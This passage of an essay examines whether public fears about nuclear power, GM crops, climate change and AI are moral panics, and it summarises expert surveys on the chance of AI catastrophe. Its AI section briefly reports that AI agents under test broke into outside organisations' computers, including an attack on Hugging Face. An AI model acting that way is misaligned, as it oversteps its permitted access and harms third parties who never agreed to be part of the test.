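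Bisconti's experiments suggest that people are reconsidering the benefits of nuclear power more than its danger. In 2025 she showed respondents a graph of how reliably different clean sources produce electricity, and the share strongly in favour of nuclear power rose from 29 to 44 per cent. In 2026 she showed eight statements, half of them about safety, and the share rose only from 30 to 33 per cent. She asked again immediately, so the larger effect may not have lasted. If it did, people were accepting the danger for the sake of the benefit, and they could do so without thinking that they had exaggerated the danger before.

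### What "excessive" can mean

Someone who fears a reactor can be wrong about how likely an accident is, how much harm it would do, or both. Suppose a protester in 1979 expected a meltdown somewhere in the world about every fifteen years, each killing 100,000 people. An engineer who trusted the Reactor Safety Study would have expected one about every fifty years from the world's roughly 400 reactors, usually with few deaths. There have been three meltdown accidents since the start of 1979, about one every sixteen years, so the protester was nearly right about frequency and the engineer underestimated it by a factor of about three. But the protester overestimated deaths by a factor of about 25 even for Chernobyl, if the Forum's estimate is right.

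Three accidents are also weak evidence about the worst that could happen. A fourth might be far deadlier, and the protester could still be proved right about that. This part of the question remains as open as Ungar thought.

People who agree on both numbers can still differ over how much the harm matters. One person may consider 4,000 deaths from a single accident, along with the loss of a region, worse than 4,000 unnoticed deaths from soot. Death counts can't refute that moral preference. But at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.06 for reactor accidents, anyone who prefers coal to nuclear power on these grounds has to count one death from a reactor accident as worse than about 400 from coal, a ratio few people would defend.

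Whether a fear was excessive also depends on what people could have known at the time. In 1979 a cautious citizen had only 500 reactor-years of experience to judge by and a safety estimate whose summary its own sponsor had disowned, so opposing new plants was reasonable. By 2011 the German government had far more experience of reactors and a good idea of the harm coal smoke does, since Markandya and Wilkinson had published their figures four years earlier. It still closed reactors in response to the danger in the news and left coal plants running, a mistake Furedi and Sunstein would both recognize. The charge of overreaction is strongest against that decision, and it doesn't depend on hindsight.

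## Genetically modified crops: a health fear with a moral core

Nuclear power has killed people, though its critics and defenders dispute how many. Nobody has shown that eating an approved genetically modified (GM) crop has killed anyone, yet most people in several rich countries oppose GM food, and many of them say it is dangerous. They may be misjudging the risk, or they may have a moral objection that they express as a worry about health because regulators are more likely to listen to that.

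### How European opposition formed

Scientists made the first GM crops by inserting a gene from another species into a plant. Some soybeans, for example, received a bacterial gene that lets them survive the weedkiller glyphosate. British shoppers accepted the first GM food that reached them, a tomato paste that the supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling in February 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary tomato paste, and it sold well for more than two years.

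The British government's admission about BSE followed in March. That autumn GM soybeans from the American company Monsanto arrived in European ports mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not avoid them. The two events were scientifically unrelated, but in both cases industry had changed food in a way nobody could see, and officials vouched for its safety. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at a Scottish research institute, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed his rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, judged his experiments flawed, but newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein foods" in early 1999 and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands.

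BSE can't fully explain the opposition to GM food, because more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against it in 1997, four years before Austria found its first case of BSE. The objections were also never only about health. According to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026), critics at the time warned of allergies and antibiotic resistance, but also of corporate control over farmers and of modified genes escaping into other crops.

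The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In 1999 a group of governments, including those of France, Italy and Denmark, announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients, but no law imposed the pause. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that six countries had banned approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel expressly declined to decide whether GM food was safe.

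### The evidence on health

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published the best-known review in 2016. Their committee considered about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had been eating GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where few people ate it. Cancer, diabetes, coeliac disease and autism had not risen faster in North America. This comparison could miss a small effect, and the committee warned against applying its findings to every future crop.

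The committee gave less support to the industry's other claims. It found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster, and it called weeds that had evolved resistance to glyphosate a major problem.

Later evidence has not overturned the finding on health. In 2018 Elisa Pellegrino and colleagues pooled 21 years of field data on maize and found that GM varieties contained about 29 per cent less mycotoxin, a poison produced by mould. Insects do less damage to these plants, so mould has fewer places to enter.

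*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) cites a 2015 survey in which 88 per cent of American scientists but only 37 per cent of the public thought GM food safe to eat. The gap was wider than on any other issue in the survey, including evolution and climate change.

### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Delaying a crop does harm only if the crop would have done some good, and the usual example of such a crop is Golden Rice. In 2000 a team led by Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced a rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries.

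In 2006 Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated that the rice could save between 5,500 and 39,700 lives a year in India. The range is wide because the benefit depends on how many people would eat the rice and how much of the vitamin they would absorb. In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that the delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India since 2002.

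That second figure assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from 2002, which is doubtful. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and one with much more appeared only in 2005. Breeders then spent years on a line that yielded less than local varieties, and had to switch to another. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argue that these failures, more than activists, kept the rice out of farmers' fields. Potrykus replied to such criticism that regulation had slowed the breeding. Both explanations probably account for part of the delay, but nobody has convincingly shown how much each contributed. More recently, opponents have clearly caused some of the delay. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permits in April 2024 after a petition by farmers' groups and Greenpeace.

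Supporters of GM crops moralize as well. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) describes a 2016 letter in which 110 Nobel laureates told Greenpeace to end its campaign against Golden Rice and used the phrase "crime against humanity". That comes close to casting Greenpeace as a folk devil, and the charge depends on uncertain estimates of harm.

### Opposition at any price

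Scott and colleagues tested whether Americans were weighing risks at all. In the summer of 2013 they surveyed 1,022 people online, chosen to match the population in age, sex and income, and kept the 859 who passed attention checks. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, including "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers then excluded 56 people whose answers contradicted each other. Of the remaining 803, 515 (64 per cent) opposed the practice, and 366 of these opponents (71 per cent) agreed with the statement. The researchers called them absolutists. Psychologists call such a value "protected" because its holder refuses to trade it against money or other benefits.

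Participants also read short accounts of people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Disgust, but not anger, distinguished absolutists from other opponents. For fishing that kills dolphins, the reverse was true. Absolutists on GM food were also more easily disgusted in general, which suggests to Scott and colleagues that disgust partly causes the opposition.

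Gray and Schein (2016) pointed out in their reply, *No Absolutism Here*, that people who oppose GM food also think it harmful, so responding to the statement means imagining something they don't believe possible. Most people would agree that child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, and their reason would be that it harms children. Using the same data, Gray and Schein found that perceived risk predicted support for restrictions far better than disgust did. It was a slightly better predictor among absolutists than among other opponents.

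They put the difference at 24 times for the whole sample and more than 30 times for absolutists. These figures are too high because risk and disgust overlap, and the calculation gives nearly all the overlap to risk. With a method that divides the overlap, risk comes out at about four times disgust for the whole sample. That is still a large difference, and the child prostitution example is a good one. People can refuse to trade something off and also think it harmful, so absolutism doesn't show that the health worry is a pretence.

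The survey statement may also be too easy to agree with. On the same measure, 72 per cent of participants were absolutely opposed to killing dolphins. Jauernig and colleagues surveyed 636 Germans and gave supporters of GM food reversed versions of the statements, for example that it should be legal however great its risks. Supporters agreed on average with 1.4 of their three statements, and opponents with 2.3 of theirs. The gap remained when supporters and opponents with equally strong views were compared, so opponents do seem more absolutist. But few supporters can have meant that they would accept unlimited risk, and some opponents were presumably overstating their views too.

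Other psychologists dispute the role of disgust. The questionnaire that Scott and colleagues used lets people say that a situation would bother or upset them, which need not mean that it disgusts them. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) measured disgust more narrowly, by asking about reactions such as gagging. Measured this way, disgust had almost no connection with views on GM food, but a tendency to feel "creeped out" was connected with them. In a follow-up, *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) reported that people mainly felt worry and suspicion when they thought about GM food. If so, the emotion behind the opposition is closer to fear of an uncertain threat, as Ungar would expect.

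How opponents respond when told that the technology is safe or useful should be better evidence than how they describe their own views. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues showed 355 online workers ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness in poor countries. About half read the arguments before answering the questions, and 29 per cent of them were absolutists, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the arguments afterwards. The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In a later conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019), the same researchers claimed that opponents respond specifically to arguments that address their moral objections.

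Their newest study suggests that absolutism is at least as common in Europe as in the United States. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found that 93 per cent of French, 87 per cent of German and 81 per cent of American opponents would ban GM food regardless of its risks and benefits. These opponents were also more willing than others to campaign against it, which suggests that they were not just agreeing carelessly with a survey statement.

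These results are hard to reconcile with the view that concern about risk is a calculation free of morality. But they don't show that concern about risk is only a moral objection in disguise, because perceived risk is the best predictor of what people want the government to do. People who find GM food unnatural may therefore think it more dangerous, and people who think it dangerous may come to see selling it as wrong. Surveys taken at one moment cannot show which judgement came first. Hier's view that people mix moral judgements with judgements about risk fits this evidence better than Ungar's separation of the two.

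But a moral objection doesn't make the opposition to GM crops a moral panic. The opposition has lasted for a quarter of a century, and the closest it has to a folk devil is Monsanto, a rich company with good lawyers. Few opponents want to punish the farmers who grow the crops or the people who eat them.

### Objections that food safety does not answer

In *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, the philosopher Comstock separates objections to genetic modification as such from objections to its consequences. He rejects the former and thinks the latter have some merit but don't justify giving up GM crops. Several of the opponents' main objections concern consequences other than illness.

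One concern is the control of seed. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that many consumers worry about patents and the fate of small farmers. Monsanto's contracts forbade farmers to save seed for replanting, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld its patent against an Indiana farmer who had replanted soybeans. Scott and colleagues answer that people also oppose crops such as Golden Rice, which non-profit groups develop for the poor, so hostility to corporations cannot fully explain the opposition. Companies also patent conventionally bred plants in some countries, so the complaint is partly about patent law.

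Consent is a stronger objection. A person may reasonably want to know what is in their food even if it is harmless, as a vegetarian does. British shoppers bought the labelled tomato paste, though they were not necessarily the people who later protested. In three of the four stories in Scott and colleagues' survey, participants were more disgusted when the person eating the food didn't know it was modified, and the researchers suspect this was a reaction to deception by the seller. The best evidence comes from Vermont, which in July 2016 became the first American state to require labels on GM food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition there then fell by 19 per cent relative to the rest of the country, which suggests that not all opponents were complete absolutists.

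The third complaint is that nobody can recall a plant once it has spread. In 2006 American officials found traces of an unapproved GM rice in the commercial supply, five years after the field trials ended. They judged it safe to eat, but foreign buyers restricted imports, and Bayer, which owned the rice, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million. The case shows that growers who want to avoid GM crops can't always rely on promises of containment, though it doesn't show that escaped genes damage nature.

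### The EU's new rules

Newer methods such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, can alter a plant's own genes without adding foreign ones. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the 2001 GM law covered these plants too. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for them, Regulation 2026/1388. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to European GM regulation in three decades. According to the European Commission, the new rules came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, so the old rules apply until then.

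The regulation creates two categories of plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs). NGT-1 plants have at most 20 changes of a kind that conventional breeding could also have produced, and regulators will treat them much like ordinary crops. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and will still need risk assessment, authorization and labels. Crops that contain genes from unrelated species stay under the old law.

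This would be an odd place to draw the line if the only aim were to protect health. Conventional breeders have produced dangerous plants, such as the Lenape potato, which growers abandoned around 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. If the National Academies are right, a foreign gene is not a sign of danger. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026), which favours biotechnology, therefore argues that Europe should have deregulated both kinds of crop. The line does match many people's sense of what is natural. It also has a practical justification, since laboratories often can't tell an edited gene from a natural mutation, which made the old law hard to enforce.

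Opponents won some concessions unrelated to food safety. A plant that tolerates weedkiller cannot count as NGT-1, and developers must disclose relevant patents in a public database (Mondaq, *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules also exclude edited plants from organic farming, which *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists among the reform's limitations. But opponents lost on consent. Because only the seed will carry a label, shoppers will have no simple way to tell whether bread or vegetables come from an NGT-1 plant (CommentCaMarche, *Ces OGM nouvelle génération seront bientôt dans nos champs et nos assiettes*, 2026). Friends of the Earth accused the EU of putting the profits of a few biotechnology giants before farmers' rights.

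GM food became a less urgent subject, but not because scientists had persuaded the public. In the surveys of Jauernig and colleagues and of Inbar and colleagues, most Germans still opposed it decades after the first scare. In a 2019 EU survey, 27 per cent of people named GM ingredients among their concerns about food. Governments then took a new group of gene-edited plants, called NGT-1, out of the GM category and left that category in place. This settlement may last as long as people accept that the edited plants are different. Unlabelled soybeans helped to start the European dispute in 1996, and shops will be able to sell unlabelled food from NGT-1 plants from July 2028.

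## Climate change as the model case

Scientists knew of the danger of climate change long before most people feared it, whereas opponents of GM food feared an illness that scientists looked for and did not find. Global warming also fits Beck's description of the risk society better than reactors or crops do. Nobody can see carbon dioxide or feel the planet's average temperature rise by one degree. A tonne of the gas has the same effect wherever someone emits it. Much of it stays in the air for centuries, so many of the people it will harm have not been born. Most of the people who emit it are breaking no rule when they drive to work, heat their homes or make cement.

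The public depended on experts even to learn which gas was responsible. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), part of Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics, reports that only 38 per cent of American adults in 1981 had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. Few understood that burning fossil fuels was the main cause. Canadians polled blamed industrial pollution, nuclear tests and space exploration in roughly equal numbers. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, had known of the problem since the early 1970s but did little, because warming did not seem like a "back yard" issue that would bring people out to protest.

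Climate change has no obvious end, so if the risk society account is right, public worry about it should last. Ungar studied the early history of that worry nine years before he contrasted moral panics with the risk society, and found something closer to a short-lived scare.

### The summer of 1988

In November 1987 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a congressional committee that global warming would soon be apparent. Reporters largely ignored him, and newspapers were full of stories about a severe winter storm. Hansen suggested to the staff of Senator Timothy Wirth that hearings might work better in hot weather, and they held the next one in the summer. On 23 June 1988, during a drought, the temperature in Washington reached a record high, and Hansen told the senators he was 99 per cent confident that a long-term warming trend was under way.

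American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987. Members of Congress introduced 32 bills on climate, and by September 58 per cent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect. Dunlap (2013), in *Climate Change Skepticism and Denial*, says that Hansen's testimony helped turn a little-known issue into a widely recognized social problem.

Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, attributes more of the rise in public concern to the weather. Scientists had been making similar claims for years, but the public paid little attention until the drought created what he calls a social scare. He thinks people are most likely to accept claims about the environment when those claims "piggyback on dramatic real-world events". This also explains the decline, because people became less receptive as the drought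 receded, and global warming lost some of its standing as a "celebrity" problem. The following winter was cold in the United States, and editors wanted something new.

The coverage also contained the kind of distortion Cohen found after Clacton. Hansen had not said the greenhouse effect caused the drought, but some reporters wrote that he had, and repetition led many people to believe it. Stephen Schneider, another climate scientist, worried that the public would dismiss the science when the next cold, wet season arrived. He also admitted that scientists who wanted coverage had to leave out caveats, and that it was hard to be both effective and honest. Several respected colleagues rebuked Hansen in public.

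Hansen's forecast that the world would be markedly hotter by the early 2000s proved correct. A sociologist who compared the headlines of 1988 with the scientists' statements would have found exaggeration, but would have been wrong to infer from it that the danger was small.

The economist Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, had already described this pattern as an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts know about a problem and the public ignores it. Then some event alarms people, who enthusiastically assume society can solve the problem. As they realize what a solution would cost, their interest declines. Finally the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (Downs, quoted in Cahn).

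Downs expected the environment to fade from public attention more slowly than most issues, partly because people could see pollution and could blame rich polluters for it. Warming had neither advantage in 1989, since it was invisible and, according to AIP's history, the story lacked an interesting villain.

Press coverage of climate change fell after 1988 but then fluctuated around a much higher level than in the early 1980s. Downs's model allows for this, because he thought that institutions created during a burst of enthusiasm usually outlive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which examined the American government, found that organizational activity peaked at the same time as public concern or just afterwards. The most important new climate institution was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses the science. Governments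 had planned it before the drought, but it first met in November 1988 and has issued reports ever since, regardless of the weather.

### Concern from 1989 to 2026

Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they worry about global warming. The share who worry "a great deal" was as low as 25 per cent in 2011, reached 45 per cent in 2017 and 46 per cent in 2020, and was 44 per cent in March 2026. These are large swings, but when a moral panic ends the subject more or less disappears, and that did not happen even in 2011. Gallup's recent figures on climate are among the highest in the series, although the conservative blog Power Line once cited Downs in a post about the "slow and agonizing death spiral" of the environmental movement.

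Worry has not followed the danger closely, however. Legal Planet's *Public Focus on Climate Change Slow to Develop, Hard to Sustain* (2009) discusses Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell between 2006 and 2009 from 91 to 75 per cent among Democrats, from 79 to 53 per cent among independents and from 59 to 35 per cent among Republicans. The article appeared a week before the "Climategate" affair, in which hackers released British climate scientists' emails, so the affair, which people often blame for such losses of confidence, did not cause this one. The article suggests that the recession and the debate over health care had distracted people, while doubting that this could explain why they changed their minds about the evidence. Worry in Gallup's polls reached its low point in March 2011, just after 2010, which was as hot as any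 year on record.

Alarm fell in those years while the harm grew, which suggests that the public was underreacting.

The national average also hides a partisan divide. According to UPI (2026), only 6 per cent of Republicans worry a great deal about climate change, compared with a majority of Democrats. Gallup finds that worry has risen among Democrats and independents since 2017, while Republicans worry less than they used to. Lasting concern is therefore found mainly in part of the population, which makes climate change a doubtful fit for the panic theorists' criterion of consensus.

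Whether attention was steady depends on what researchers measure. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern*, an older review of polls, found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems but still supported protecting the environment. Someone can stop thinking about warming for months and still say it worries them when Gallup calls. Ungar and Downs were describing an issue's prominence, which is volatile, whereas the risk society account is more plausible as a claim about underlying worry.

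### Panics inside a long process

Rohloff, who had complained with Wright that panic researchers neglect history, tried to explain how brief scares and lasting concern fit together. *Shifting the focus* (Rohloff, 2011) borrows from the German sociologist Norbert Elias, who read European etiquette books from 1530 onwards and found that the standards for eating, blowing one's nose and other bodily matters gradually became stricter. Elias connected this to the growth of states that took control of violence. As life became safer and people depended on more strangers, they had to restrain themselves and plan further ahead. He called this a civilizing process, but he did not mean that it was progress, and he thought it could reverse if danger became as unpredictable as it had once been. Later writers use "civilizing offensive" for a deliberate campaign to improve other people's manners.

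Rohloff treats a moral panic as a short episode within a longer process. It begins when people think that self-restraint is failing, whether or not it is, and campaign to restore it or speed up its development. For climate change, the longer process is a growing concern for nature, which she traces in texts from 1800 onwards.

Rohloff's (2012) thesis, *Climate Change, Moral Panic, and Civilization*, compares modern "green guides", which explain how to live green and stop global warming, to old manners books. In January 2008 she found 26 of these guides in two small Sydney bookshops. She also searched a library catalogue and found that new titles had peaked in 1990, after the hot summer of 1988, and again in 2008, after Hurricane Katrina and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*.

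She found much in this material that resembles a panic. Gore called inaction "deeply unethical". Campaigners treated warming as a symptom of something larger, such as greed or overconsumption, which Garland regards as the mark of a real moral panic. The New Zealand television programme *Wa$ted* showed wasteful people in police-style photographs with the word "guilty" across the screen. She considers the climate change "denier", a term that recalls Holocaust denial, the likeliest folk devil, and she also lists governments, big corporations, the extremely rich and drivers of large cars. Unlike Mods or muggers, most of these have the power to defend themselves.

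Rohloff concludes that climate campaigns are not moral panics in the classic sense and that concern about climate change is not necessarily an irrational overreaction. A reviewer of one of her papers still called her a climate change sceptic, just because she had used the term "moral panic".

She reaches her conclusion partly by changing the tests. She sets volatility aside, reasonably, because Goode and Ben-Yehuda contradict themselves about it when they count Europe's witch craze, which lasted nearly three centuries, as a moral panic. She measures disproportion partly by how much attention to a problem changes over time, and many new public issues would qualify by that measure. Her catalogue search for phrases such as "green living" must also have found books that had little to do with climate.

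Rohloff's examples are still useful because they show where Hier's theory applies. Everyone burns fuel, but some people burn much more than others, so campaigners can turn a shared problem into a matter of personal conduct. The hostility is mild, though. She notes that some of the name-calling is almost tongue in cheek, and few people want owners of large cars arrested.

Cohen wondered whether campaigners might deliberately use the techniques of a moral panic to overcome indifference to real suffering. Rohloff is wary of this, because frightening people may make them avoid the subject, and a campaign against bad habits may end up treating people with those habits as bad.

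### Two alarms in the British press

Climate sceptics can panic as well as campaigners. Rohloff (2013), in *Moral panics as civilising and decivilising processes*, identifies three possible panics: campaigners' alarm about runaway warming, sceptics' alarm about scientists who supposedly conspire to exaggerate it, and campaigners' hostility to "deniers". She reports that by 2011 Ungar was writing about disproportionality in the claims of both sides, which fits poorly with his earlier view that the question of disproportionality does not arise for risks.

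Ruiu (2019), in *Moral panics and newspaper reporting in Britain*, tested the idea of moral panic on 958 news articles published between 1988 and 2016, together with documents from think tanks. She found that the newspapers had split into a centre-left group and a centre-right group, and that each group's coverage had features of a moral panic. She argues that the conservative version prevailed, and that the confusion the two created together favoured the status quo. She also found connections between conservative think tanks and the oil industry, and believes these think tanks influenced the sceptical story line that newspapers repeated.

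Ruiu's account implies that the charge of alarmism can be part of a campaign. The charge predates the scare of 1988. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that warming could be catastrophic, and days later the National Academy of Sciences published a more reassuring assessment. Officials in the Reagan administration used the Academy's report to call the agency "alarmist". AIP's history describes how the fossil-fuel industry paid for studies and advertisements to persuade the public that there was nothing to worry about.

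The temperature record discredits the sceptical story, rather than the oil companies' interest in it, which does not make it false. The sceptics also seem not to have prevailed in British politics, since only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. They more plausibly influenced public opinion, at least in the United States. In a 2025 Gallup poll reported by Mahoning Matters, 41 per cent of Americans said the news exaggerates global warming and 38 per cent said the news underestimates it. NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that about one American in five wrongly thinks scientists disagree a lot about whether the world is warming.

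### How far AI resembles climate change

People who worry about advanced AI often cite climate change as a precedent, and the comparison holds in several ways. In both cases, the public depends on specialists to learn of the danger, no single government can deal with it alone, and the benefits arrive before the worst of the feared harm. Andreessen's charge of moral panic also resembles the Reagan officials' charge of alarmism. The comparison is weaker on timing, measurement and profit.

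Carbon dioxide does most of its warming within about a decade of its release, but people had burned coal for more than a century before the warming stood out clearly from natural variation. Harm from AI can come much sooner, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Short lags should make it easier to learn from small failures, but they could also leave much less time to respond to a large one. Nobody knows whether a catastrophic loss of control would follow years of visible warnings or come suddenly.

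The analogy fails most clearly on measurement. Instruments in Hawaii recorded about 315 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1958 and now record more than 420. Physics connects that concentration to the harm. In 1979 an American panel estimated that doubling the concentration would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, and in 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4. Anyone can therefore show that a newspaper predicting 15 degrees is exaggerating.

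Researchers also test AI models constantly, but the tests become too easy to measure further progress. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the best score rose from about 44 per cent in 2020 to about 90 per cent in 2024. More importantly, test scores measure what a system can do, and no accepted theory converts them into a probability that people will lose control of it. Experts' estimates of that probability run from almost nothing to near certainty. Ungar's problem of judging whether concern is proportionate therefore remains serious for existential concern about AI, though it has largely gone for climate change.

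AI also differs from climate change in how people who profit from the technology talk about its dangers. Oil companies mostly played down the danger of their product in public. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed that Exxon's scientists had forecast global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company emphasized doubt. In AI, some of the people with the most to gain have issued the warnings, while others with a great deal to gain, such as Andreessen, dismiss them. This makes the self-interested side harder to identify than in the climate debate.

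Reducing the risks of AI also does not require billions of people to change their habits. A handful of companies build the most powerful systems, so the problem is more like nuclear power. Governments could regulate those companies much more easily than they can regulate everyone who drives a car.

Climate change and AI now both have international scientific assessments. The IPCC's volunteer scientists review the published literature every five to seven years, and governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it cautious but hard for those governments to disown. The International AI Safety Report came out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. Some thirty countries nominate advisers, but governments do not approve the text. The first full edition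 appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, a much faster pace than the IPCC's. However, the report has less official weight, and AI has no treaty like the 1992 climate convention for it to inform. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI, whose official standing is closer to the IPCC's.

The IPCC became more confident over time. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, in 2007 it called human activity very likely to be the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Its confidence could grow because each report had several more years of warming to examine in the same atmosphere. The AI report lacks this advantage because each edition has to assess systems that mostly did not exist when the previous one appeared, and findings about older systems may not apply to them.

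The AI report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may impose useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait. Politicians faced much the same choice over the climate in 1988. Waiting gave them a clearer answer but led to more warming. With AI, governments could wait as long and still be uncertain, because by then the question will be about newer systems.

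## Expert disagreement and blame in concern about AI

For Ungar, the most important marks of a technological hazard are expert disagreement and shifting blame. There is now evidence on both for AI. Several groups have asked researchers how likely a catastrophe is, and in 2026 AI systems under test broke into the computers of outside organizations, which gave people an actual harm to blame someone for.

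### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, starting in 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes the latest round. In December 2024 the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues the year before. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. Its main question was how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The group did not publish the answers until September 2026, but they predate all of that year's accidents.

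Two newer surveys asked about different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a standing panel of experts on the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The panel answered once assuming AI progresses slowly until 2030 and once assuming it progresses rapidly. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a survey by the news site Cybernews about an AI-caused catastrophe this century. The 2023 figures in the table come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

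| Survey | Date | Respondents | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Expert panel | Median by 2100: 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 researchers | More than 40% of them gave at least 10% |

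The 10 per cent figures from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute refer to different events. The institute would count a pandemic caused by AI that killed a billion people, but not AI taking permanent control of the world without killing anyone. AI Impacts would count only the second.

The medians also don't show how much the researchers disagree. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of its question in 2024, 51 per cent of the researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Because the answers cover the whole scale, nobody can show that a claim about the danger is exaggerated by saying that no expert holds it.

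Claims about what experts believe are easier to check. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligent AI with current methods, says the median researcher sees about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". The figure is right, but the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive and are disempowered. The claim that only a few loud insiders are worried would be further from the truth.

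Researchers disagree at least as much about timing. AI Impacts asks them for the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But the 2024 answer for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098. Since occupations are made up of tasks, a gap of 56 years makes little sense, and the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why it exists.

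Experts also disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match capable people at most intellectual work. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent of researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI already existed and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. Some of them must mean different things by the term.

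Answers about extinction seem to depend less on wording. AI Impacts assigns researchers at random to different versions of the question, according to its *FAQ*, and in 2023 every version had a median of 5 or 10 per cent. Researchers therefore answer fairly consistently, but they could do so without any way to know the answer. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He still thought it reasonable to put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 per cent, as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

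Ten per cent may have become a conventional way of saying that something is unlikely but much too likely to ignore. When researchers asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, the answers also converged on 10 per cent, presumably because the models were trained on text in which people repeat that figure.

Experts also rank other harms above extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents were seriously concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information over the next thirty years, while 46 per cent were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. These answers are compatible with a median of 10 per cent, because a person can think there is a one in ten chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes,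 which are already here.

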